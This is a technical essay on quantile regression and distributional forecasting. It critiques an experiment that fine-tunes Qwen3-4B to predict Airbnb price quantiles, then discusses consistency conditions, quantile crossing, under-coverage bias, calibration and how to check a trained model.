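Zhu and colleagues tested three of the four recipes, and matching in two versions, on their Airbnb listings, each with at least four monthly prices. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, on 768,001 listings and compared the losses on 50,000 validation listings. The input contained the listing's text and eight neighbours, the listings from the same city with the most similar text. Each neighbour came with its title and nine empirical quantiles of its price. The input ended with 99 special tokens, one per quantile level, and a shared linear layer turned the model's final state at each token into a predicted log price. They converted the predictions back to dollars before scoring.

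The test used three measures. The average percentage error is the absolute difference between a listing's predicted and empirical deciles, divided by the empirical decile and averaged over the nine deciles and all listings. The CRPS skill score is one minus the ratio of the model's CRPS to that of a fixed reference forecast, the distribution of all training targets, so higher is better. The relative width of the 95 per cent interval is the width of the predicted interval divided by the listing's median price. This interval runs from the 0.02 to the 0.98 quantile on a grid of 99 levels, so its nominal coverage is actually 96 per cent.

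| Training loss | Average percentage error | CRPS skill | Relative interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss on the median | 32.80 | 0.5331 | 151.78 |
| Pinball loss on empirical quantiles | 32.66 | 0.5332 | 151.27 |
| Matching, absolute error | 26.55 | 0.4682 | 3.55 |
| Matching, squared error | 26.64 | 0.4737 | 4.15 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that matching is the right choice when the labels are empirical quantiles, because its target converges to the true quantile as the number of prices grows. They take the wide intervals of the other two recipes as a sign of the bias they had derived for the empirical-quantile label and of the information lost in the median label. They find the better CRPS of the pinball recipes unsurprising, since the CRPS is an integral of pinball losses, and think it does not justify the "massively inflated prediction intervals" that come with it.

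### Problems with that reading

The paper's theory predicts narrow intervals for the median label. For nine prices and a normal outcome, the earlier calculations put the interval from the empirical-quantile label at more than three times the width of the interval from the median label. In the experiment, the two widths differ by 0.3 per cent, and the median label gives the slightly wider interval.

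The matched intervals are also narrow. The formula in the paper multiplies by 100, so 3.55 is a percentage, and for a listing with a median price of 100 dollars, the interval that should hold 96 per cent of prices is about 3.55 dollars wide. The same model misses the listing's deciles by about 27 per cent on average. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, an earlier paper in the same line of research, prints the same factor of 100, but its widths, such as 0.20 for used cars, only make sense as fractions. If the Airbnb widths were fractions too, the pinball intervals would be 152 times the median price, and a forecast that wide could hardly have the better CRPS, so the Airbnb widths should be read as percentages.

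No coverage figures accompany these widths, but other reported results limit how high the coverage can be. On the test set, the model trained by matching has an interval width of 7.17 per cent and an average symmetrised error of 27.14 per cent for the predicted median. This error is the gap between the predicted and actual medians divided by their average, so it can't exceed 200 per cent for any listing. When a listing's actual and predicted medians both lie inside the interval, its error is at most twice the relative width, so these listings can contribute at most 14.3 points to the average. The other 12.8 points must come from listings whose actual median lies outside the interval. Even if all those forecasts had the largest possible error, these listings would have to make up at least 6 per cent of the total. If no forecast is off by more than a factor of two, they make up at least 19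 per cent.

The CRPS is the strongest evidence against the claim that the intervals are inflated, because it penalises needless width. If the matched spread were the true one, a new listing's log price would vary around the forecast by only about 0.008. A forecast about forty times wider, like those from the pinball recipes, would then have an expected CRPS about 17 times that of the true distribution. Instead, the wide forecasts have the lower CRPS, by 12 per cent. Because the CRPS is strictly proper, their advantage isn't merely an artefact of the training loss, although training on something close to the evaluation score does help, as Zhu and colleagues say.

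### What the two-level model predicts

All of this fits if prices differ a lot between flats with similar descriptions but hardly vary for a single flat. Zhu and colleagues do not offer this explanation. It is reconstructed from their reported figures using a two-level model, and the real data are surely messier than the model.

There are two unknowns, $\omega$ and $\sigma$, and the row for absolute-error matching is enough to set them. Under matching the forecast for every decile misses by the listing's unknown level, and with many prices per listing the expected percentage error is

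$$e^{\omega^2/2}\,\big(2\Phi(\omega) - 1\big).$$

This gives 26.4 per cent at $\omega = 0.32$. A value of $\sigma = 0.008$ then gives a relative width of 3.5 per cent. With both numbers fixed, the model has no freedom left for the other recipes:

| Recipe | Spread of the forecast | Error, model | Error, reported | Width, model | Width, reported | Coverage of a new listing's price, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
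| Pinball loss on the median | 0.320 | 33.9 | 32.80 | 149 | 151.78 | 96% |
| Pinball loss on empirical quantiles | 0.328 | 34.3 | 32.66 | 153 | 151.27 | 96% |
| Matching, absolute error (fitted) | 0.008 | 26.4 | 26.55 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 4% |
| Pooled pinball loss | 0.320 | 33.9 | not tested | 149 | not tested | 96% |

The agreement for the pinball rows is close, considering that neither was used in the fit. The exact values of $\omega$ and $\sigma$ matter less than their ratio. With $\omega = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the levels are wrong (a width of 199 for the median label and 8.9 for matching), but the pattern is the same.

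In this account, the two pinball recipes agree because hosts who rarely change their prices supply almost the same label at every quantile level, so both losses are close to ordinary quantile regression. The recipes' wide intervals are about right for someone who has only the text, while the 3.55 per cent interval would contain a new listing's price about one time in 25.

The model also explains why matching has the lower percentage error. That error compares a predicted decile with the same decile of the individual listing, so it is nearly a relative version of the matching loss. At the median, all the recipes should do about equally well, with an error of 26 per cent. At level 0.9, the pinball forecast is the price that one such flat in ten exceeds, about 1.5 times the typical price. This forecast is correct, but it has an error of about 60 per cent when scored against each listing's own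 0.9-quantile, which is close to that listing's usual price. A breakdown by level for each loss would test this directly, but the published comparison contains only the average.

Within the matching recipes, wider forecasts have better CRPS, as expected if all of them are too narrow. Squared error gave a slightly wider interval and a slightly higher skill score than absolute error. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues kept the quantiles in order by predicting non-negative gaps between them. The width doubled from 3.55 to 7.16 per cent, the average error barely changed (26.55 to 26.51), and the CRPS fell by 1.3 per cent. In the two-level model, doubling the forecast's $\sigma$ lowers the expected CRPS by 1.7 per cent on the log scale.

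The two-level model gets one number clearly wrong. It implies that matching should have a CRPS about 1.4 times that of the pinball recipes, but the reported skill scores imply a ratio of 1.14. Expensive listings are a plausible reason. On the test set, the total absolute error of the matched model's median was 50 per cent of the total of the listings' median prices, whereas the two-level model gives 25 per cent. So a minority of expensive listings must account for much of the error in dollars. When a price lies far above every predicted quantile, narrow and wide forecasts have similar losses, which pulls the ratio towards 1. A normal distribution with the same $\omega$ for every text can't reproduce this effect.

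With absolute-error matching, the average error fell from 29.54 per cent without retrieved neighbours to 25.85 per cent with sixteen, which in the fit corresponds to $\omega$ falling from about 0.36 to 0.31. The spread between flats therefore depends partly on the model's input. A better input would justifiably narrow the pinball intervals, but it wouldn't make a host change prices less often.

### What the experiment leaves untested

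It is unclear from the paper's definition of the CRPS whether each forecast was scored against the listing's median price, one of its monthly prices, or all of them. For the Airbnb data this makes little difference, because each listing's prices are so close together. Under the fitted values, the standard deviation is 0.3200 for the log of the median and 0.3201 for the log of a single price. In data with more variation within each case, the choice would matter a great deal, because scoring against the median would favour the spread $\omega$ and make a forecast of the actual outcomes look too wide.

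*Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* measured calibration against one observed price per item, averaging over the levels the gap between the nominal level and the share of prices below the forecast. Its best model had gaps of 0.042, 0.054 and 0.076 on three datasets. Under the two-level model, the matched Airbnb forecasts have a gap of about 0.24, close to the 0.25 of a forecast that gives the median at every level. The paper's results for used boats also show that interval width alone can be misleading, since the model with the narrowest intervals, a fine-tuned Phi-3B, had the worst calibration, with a gap of 0.453.

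Zhu and colleagues did not include the pooled pinball loss in their comparison. Their main results have rows called "Quantile Regression", but the training settings list absolute-error matching as the loss for those rows too. The name refers to the architecture, in which separate output heads read one shared state. The paper's main finding, that prediction intervals were half as wide, therefore compares two models trained by matching, and without coverage figures a narrower interval is not necessarily better.

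On Airbnb the pooled loss would probably land close to the two pinball rows. Zhu and colleagues' second dataset would give a sharper test. It records how long answers took to arrive on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The predictions are for questions with at least four answers, and the answers to one question can come minutes or hours apart. Matched intervals for this dataset were hundreds of per cent of the median wide, as they should be if matching picks up the spread within a case. Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of losses there. If $\sigma$ is of the same order as $\omega$ for these questions, the empirical-quantile label should give the widest intervals, the median label should give distinctly narrower ones, and only the pooled loss should have the right coverage for the time until an answer arrives.

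## Conditions for a consistent distributional forecast

Training on raw outcomes gives the right target at every level of the grid. For the trained forecast to converge to the conditional distribution, the following conditions are enough:

- Given $x$, each label has the same distribution as the outcome.
- The weights on cases and levels are positive and do not depend on the outcome.
- The outcome has a finite mean given $x$.
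- The model class contains the true quantile functions at all grid levels together.
- The number of independent cases grows, and the trained model's expected loss approaches the minimum.
- The grid fills the interval from 0 to 1. The widest gap between neighbouring levels shrinks to zero, and the outermost levels approach 0 and 1 at about the same speed.

If the grid also grows slowly compared with the sample size, the distribution built from the predicted quantiles converges to $F(y \mid x)$. That is, for a new input, the probability that the first-order Wasserstein distance between the two distributions exceeds any fixed tolerance goes to zero.

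On a fixed grid, all the conditions except the last make the $K$ predicted numbers converge to the true quantiles. Steinwart and Christmann showed why: a nearly minimal loss means a nearly correct quantile wherever the quantile is unique. The last condition, on the grid, extends this convergence from $K$ quantiles to the whole distribution.

### From K numbers to a distribution

Fix $x$ and let $Q$ be the true quantile function. The grid has levels $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$ with neighbours at most $d$ apart. Suppose that the predicted quantiles are in order and each is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Join them with straight lines, and use the lowest prediction for all levels below $\tau_1$ and the highest for all levels above $\tau_K$. The Wasserstein distance between this forecast and the true distribution is then at most

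$$\varepsilon + d\,\big[Q(\tau_K) - Q(\tau_1)\big] + \int_0^{\tau_1}\!\big[Q(\tau_1) - Q(u)\big]du + \int_{\tau_K}^1\!\big[Q(u) - Q(\tau_K)\big]du .$$

To prove this, we build the same kind of curve from the true quantiles at the grid levels. It differs from the forecast by at most $\varepsilon$ at every level, because the gap between two line segments is largest at an endpoint. This gives the first term.

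Between two neighbouring levels, the curve built from true quantiles and $Q$ itself both lie between $Q(\tau_k)$ and $Q(\tau_{k+1})$, so they differ by at most $Q(\tau_{k+1}) - Q(\tau_k)$ over a stretch no wider than $d$. Summing these differences over all the gaps leaves only the difference between the two outermost quantiles, which gives the second term. Beyond the outermost levels the curve is flat, and the two integrals are exactly its distance from $Q$ there.

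The error $\varepsilon$ vanishes as data accumulate. The integrals vanish as the grid extends further into the tails, because a finite mean makes $Q$ integrable. On an even grid with $\tau_K = 1 - d$, the second term also vanishes, even though $Q(\tau_K)$ may grow without limit. When $Q(1-d)$ is positive, $d\,Q(1-d)$ is at most the integral of $Q$ from $1-d$ to 1, which goes to zero.

This argument fails if the outermost level approaches 0 or 1 much faster than the gaps between levels shrink. Take an outcome with $P(Y > y) = 1/y^2$ for $y \ge 1$, which has mean 2, and a grid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If we add the level 0.999999, the forecast interpolates linearly from the 0.95 quantile, 4.47, to the new quantile, 1,000. Its mean is then about 27, although every predicted quantile is correct.

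For a standard normal outcome and nine perfect deciles, the second term is $0.1 \times 2.56 = 0.256$ and the two tail integrals add up to 0.095, so the bound is 0.35. The actual distance is 0.10. The straight lines between the deciles contribute only 0.005 of this, far less than the 0.256 in the bound, and the flat tails contribute the rest. By comparison, a forecast that puts all its probability at the median is at a distance of 0.80. With 99 levels, the bound is 0.053 and the actual distance is 0.007.

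The outer quantiles of a finer grid are harder to estimate. With 1,000 cases that share the same input, the standard error of an estimated standard normal quantile is about 0.05 at level 0.9 and 0.12 at level 0.99. The grid must therefore be refined slowly enough, as the sample grows, that its outer quantiles can still be estimated accurately.

If the mean is infinite, the tail integral is infinite for every grid. The predicted quantiles can still converge at each fixed level, which is a weaker form of consistency.

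### When the model is too simple

If a model cannot represent the true quantile functions, its fitted quantiles depend on the weights given to the levels. Suppose the outcome is exponential with mean 1, so its median is 0.69 and its 0.9-quantile is 2.30. The model can adjust only the median and always puts the 0.9-quantile 1.28 above it, as for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With equal weights on the two levels, the fitted quantiles are 0.76 and 2.04, which are the 53rd and 87th percentiles of the outcome. With nine times as much weight on level 0.9, they are 0.92 and 2.20, the 60th and 89th percentiles, and more data would not change either result.

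If each level has its own linear function of $x$, the levels no longer compete, but each line may still be the wrong shape. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernandez-Val (2006), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, worked out what the pinball loss then finds. The coefficients $\beta$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_\tau(x)\,\big(x^\top\beta - Q(\tau \mid x)\big)^2\Big], \qquad w_\tau(x) = \int_0^1 (1-u)\, f\big(u\,x^\top\beta + (1-u)\,Q(\tau \mid x) \,\big|\, x\big)\,du ,$$

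where $f$ is the density of the outcome given $x$. This is the excess loss from earlier, written as a squared error times a weight and averaged over inputs. The weight is an average density between the fitted value and the true quantile, and it is about half the density at the quantile when the fit is close. An input whose outcomes vary half as much therefore counts about twice as much for the same error in dollars.

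Angrist and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, the estimated coefficients converge to these best approximations uniformly over all quantile levels between $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$. The estimates are therefore consistent for the approximation, but not necessarily for the true conditional quantiles. A line that fits well where most inputs lie can be far off at the edges of the input range, and lines for different quantile levels can cross.

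### Outputs that cross

Estimated quantiles cannot cross if every error is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring true quantiles. For a standard normal outcome, the smallest gap between deciles is 0.25, so errors below 0.12 rule out crossing. With 99 levels the smallest gap is 0.025, so the errors must be ten times smaller. A fine grid therefore makes crossing much more likely. In *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression*, Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained an unconstrained neural network on 250 simulated cases with skewed noise. At least two of its 99 quantiles crossed at 37.9 per cent of the test inputs.

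The simplest repair is to sort the outputs. To see why this helps, write the pinball loss as

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \tau\,(y - q) + (q - y)_+ .$$

The pinball loss at level $\tau$ for forecast $q$ and outcome $y$ is $\tau(y - q) + \max(q - y, 0)$, and only the first term depends on the level. Suppose a model forecasts $a$ at level $\tau$ and a lower value $b$ at a higher level $\tau'$. Swapping the two forecasts leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged and lowers the total loss by exactly $(\tau' - \tau)(a - b)$, whatever the outcome. For example, if the model forecasts 130 at level 0.8 and 120 at level 0.9, swapping them lowers the total loss by $0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

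Any list can be sorted by repeated swaps, so sorting never raises the equally weighted sum of losses over a grid. Fakoor and colleagues prove this and the same result for isotonic projection, which replaces the outputs with the nearest ordered list. They also cite a theorem that sorting never moves the outputs further from the true quantiles. Sorting therefore makes the outputs satisfy the ordering assumption in the bound above without increasing $\varepsilon$.

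With unequal weights, sorting the quantiles can increase the loss. If level 0.8 has weight 2 and level 0.9 has weight 1 in the same example, and the outcome is 150, sorting raises the loss from 59 to 66. Whatever the outcome, sorting does not increase the loss if $w_k\tau_k$ never falls and $w_k(1-\tau_k)$ never rises as the level increases. The spacing weights of the t0 models meet this condition.

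One can also build the ordering into the model. Narayan and colleagues make the level $\tau$ an input to a deep lattice network, which interpolates in look-up tables. Constraints on neighbouring table entries force the output to increase with $\tau$ at every $x$. *Learning quantile functions without quantile crossing for distribution-free time series forecasting* (Park, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) presents another architecture that rules out crossing. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses lattices to forecast several future dates.

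Ordering makes the output a valid distribution but does not guarantee that it is accurate, and the accuracy gains from ordering alone are uneven. Narayan and colleagues tested an ordered lattice on four real datasets. Its test loss was 2 to 3 per cent lower than the unconstrained neural network's on air quality and travel times. On wine ratings and on how long members keep borrowed puzzles, it was no better until they added other constraints, such as requiring predicted ratings to rise with price.

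### Too few cases for the model

Consistency concerns the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, quantile regression tends to err in a particular direction: the upper quantiles are too low and the lower ones too high. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this in a setting that favours the method. The true quantile function is linear, the model is linear, and there are more cases than parameters. With $p$ normally distributed inputs, $n$ cases and a level $\alpha$ above 0.5, the share of new outcomes at or below the learned quantile is about

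$$\alpha - \big(\alpha - \tfrac12\big)\,\frac{p}{n} .$$

The formula holds when $p$ and $n$ are both large and their ratio is small. The noise must have a smooth density and be independent of the inputs, but its shape does not matter. With ten cases per parameter, the formula gives 86 per cent coverage for the nominal 0.9-quantile. By symmetry, the nominal 0.1-quantile covers 14 per cent, so a nominal 80 per cent interval covers about 72 per cent. The nominal 0.99-quantile covers 94 per cent, so outcomes exceed it about six times as often as they should.

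Coverage falls short mainly because errors in the coefficients make the forecast too high for some inputs and too low for others. With bell-shaped noise, the effects on coverage do not cancel. If the true 0.9-quantile is 1.28 and the forecast is 0.5 too high half the time and 0.5 too low the other half, coverage is 96 per cent in the first case and 78 in the second, which averages 87 rather than 90. Error in the intercept can push coverage either way, but Bai and colleagues proved that the coefficient error always outweighs it in their setting.

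Classical theory keeps $p$ fixed while $n$ grows, so $p/n$ goes to zero and the bias disappears. The condition of growing data therefore requires $n$ to grow faster than $p$. Bai and colleagues show that when there are many more parameters than cases and the noise is symmetric, gradient descent ends at the linear function with the smallest coefficients among those that pass through every training outcome. This function is the same for every $\alpha$, and about half of new outcomes fall below it. The estimated 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles would therefore be identical, and the interval between them would have zero width.

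*Conformal prediction* uses held-out cases to correct the average coverage. With 99 such cases, it computes the outcome minus the predicted 0.9-quantile for each and adds the 90th smallest difference to every future prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out cases and no two differences are equal, coverage averages between 90 and 91 per cent. This requires no assumption about the model. However, the method adds the same amount for all inputs, so it does not correct a forecast that is too high for some and too low for others.

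### Learning all levels at once

A model that shares parameters across levels can be worse than separate models if it has the wrong shape, as in the exponential example. If the shape is about right, sharing makes better use of the data. Suppose there are 99 outcomes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The sample median, which minimises the pinball loss at level 0.5, has a standard deviation of 5.0 around the true median, compared with 0.7 for the midpoint between the smallest and largest outcomes. A model trained only at level 0.5 therefore ignores a great deal of information about the median that the other quantiles contain.

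Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation*, used large-sample theory to show that training over all quantile levels can estimate a single quantile more efficiently than training at that level alone. In practice, training draws a random level for each case. A uniform distribution covers all levels equally, while a Beta distribution can concentrate the draws around the level of interest.

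The simulations in their 2021 paper include cases where this helps and where it hurts. The table gives the squared error of the estimated median for lattice models and three kinds of noise:

| Noise | Training cases | Levels drawn uniformly | Levels drawn near 0.5 | Almost only level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, symmetric | 100 | 0.456 | 0.509 | 0.633 |
| Small, symmetric | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
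| Large, symmetric | 100 | 6.97 | 7.53 | 7.57 |
| Large, symmetric | 1,000 | 4.33 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Large, asymmetric | 100 | 3.80 | 2.94 | 2.56 |
| Large, asymmetric | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The outer levels help when there is little noise, especially if data are scarce, but when the noise is large and asymmetric, the model fits the tails poorly and the error spreads to the median. On the real datasets, training at levels drawn mostly from around the target did as well as or better than training at the target level alone, within statistical error. The clearest gain was for air pollution at level 0.9, where the test loss fell from 14.9 to 13.9.

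Sharing can also save computation. Gradient boosting builds a forecast by adding many small models, usually decision trees, in rounds. With 99 levels, the usual versions fit 99 trees in each round. Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions*, instead fit a single small model in each round. Each time, they choose one direction, which sets how much each level should move relative to the others, and the model determines how far each case moves along it. Their predictions were about as good as those of the XGBoost library, and training was several orders of magnitude faster.

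Chapelle and colleagues prove that their method reduces the training loss to the lowest value that sums of the small models can reach. But with enough small models, the lowest training loss may come from fitting the noise, so consistency also requires a limit on the number of rounds or some other control. They note that the number of levels must grow with the amount of data to avoid imposing a fixed form on the distribution.

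### Does the pinball loss neglect calibration?

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, argue that pinball loss is a poor training objective for calibrated forecasts, in which outcomes fall at or below the $\tau$-quantile a fraction $\tau$ of the time. They prove that for any model perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, there is another with lower pinball loss at every level but worse calibration on the same data. For example, a model that outputs the observed $y_i$ at every level has zero loss but no spread.

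In that form the objection is about overfitting. Over the whole population, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true quantiles, and those are calibrated for every group of inputs. Some of the concern remains, because a trained model is never perfect, and a miscalibrated model may have a lower pinball loss than a calibrated one. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, a forecaster who sees nothing is perfectly calibrated at level 0.9 and has an expected loss of 0.248. A forecaster who sees $\mu$ but forecasts half the correct spread covers only 74 per cent of outcomes, yet has an expected loss of 0.222. The second forecast contains more information, and correcting it on held-out data would recover the coverage and lower the loss to 0.175.

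Chung and colleagues also trained a network on synthetic data and found that test calibration got worse while the test pinball loss was still falling. When the loss was lowest, the forecast was narrower than the true noise. They propose losses with separate terms for calibration and interval width, so that the user can set the balance between them. Another of their methods computes empirical quantiles from neighbouring cases and fits a regression to them. This is quantile matching with neighbours in place of repeated outcomes, so it needs many neighbours with nearly the same distribution.

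Evidence from large forecasting models does not single out the pinball loss. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports coverage errors averaged over the deciles and forecast steps of 55 dataset configurations:

| Model | Training loss | Average coverage error |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | likelihood | 0.078 |
| TiRex | pinball | 0.080 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | pinball | 0.080 |
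| Chronos-2 | pinball | 0.092 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pinball | 0.101 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | likelihood over discrete bins | 0.124 |
| Sundial | flow matching (a generative method) | 0.168 |

The models in the table differ in much more than their loss, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the loss. They were also trained on very large collections of series, whereas Chung and colleagues' objection is most serious for a flexible model trained on little data.

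Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, identify a more specific mismatch, between pinball loss and coverage error. If the forecast misses the true quantile by a small amount $\epsilon$, the coverage for that input is off by about $f\epsilon$, where $f$ is the density at the quantile. The squared coverage error is therefore about $f^2\epsilon^2$, but the excess pinball loss is only about $\tfrac12 f\epsilon^2$. If outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1 for one input and 10 for another, and forecasts of the same quantile miss by the same small amount, the first input has ten times the excess pinball loss but a hundred times the squared coverage error.

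The remedy is to multiply each case's loss by $f$, which depends only on $x$ and so leaves the target quantile unchanged. Chen and Li estimate $f$ from the distance between two predicted quantiles just above and below the target level. They then fine-tune the model with the weighted loss and apply a conformal correction. In their experiments, coverage for individual kinds of input improved substantially. The weighting would be counterproductive for a forecaster who cares about errors in dollars.

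### Checking a trained model

A calibration check should count how often held-out outcomes are at or below the forecast, at every level on the grid and every other level users will request. It must use raw outcomes, not medians or other statistics of them. The held-out data should be whole cases, such as listings the model has never seen, or later dates if the model forecasts the future.

With 1,000 independent cases, the standard error of the observed share is about 1 percentage point at level 0.9 and 0.3 at level 0.99, small enough to detect the 4-point shortfall in Bai and colleagues' example. If a case has several outcomes, the share within that case counts as one observation, because twelve prices from one host are not independent. When outcomes have ties, such as many zeros, the check is whether the share strictly below the forecast is at most $\tau$ and the share at or below it is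 at least $\tau$.

The same count should be repeated for subgroups, such as forecast steps, regions and customer types, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. In their wine data, Narayan and colleagues found that the largest gap between nominal and observed coverage, across 21 groups of countries and three levels, was 21 percentage points. Adding constraints on each group's coverage during training reduced it to 18 points on the test data. Some of such a gap may be due to chance. In a group of 50 cases, the standard error of observed coverage at the median is 7 points, and the largest of 63 gaps will look large even for a perfect model.

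The study of time-series models also grouped cases by the forecast itself, using Moirai-Small's predictions of hourly air pollution. Among the highest predictions, 27 per cent of outcomes were below the predicted 0.1-quantile, although the model looked well calibrated overall. Recalibration that applies the same correction to every forecast cannot remove this kind of error. In the study, isotonic recalibration reduced the error in overall coverage by 37 per cent, but reduced the error measured separately for different predicted values by only 15 per cent.

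A final check is to compare the model's average pinball loss at each level with that of a forecast that ignores $x$ and always gives the quantiles of the training outcomes. That forecast passes the overall coverage test but contains no information about the individual case. If a model passes the coverage tests but its loss is no lower than that forecast's, it has learned the distribution of the outcome but not how that distribution depends on $x$.
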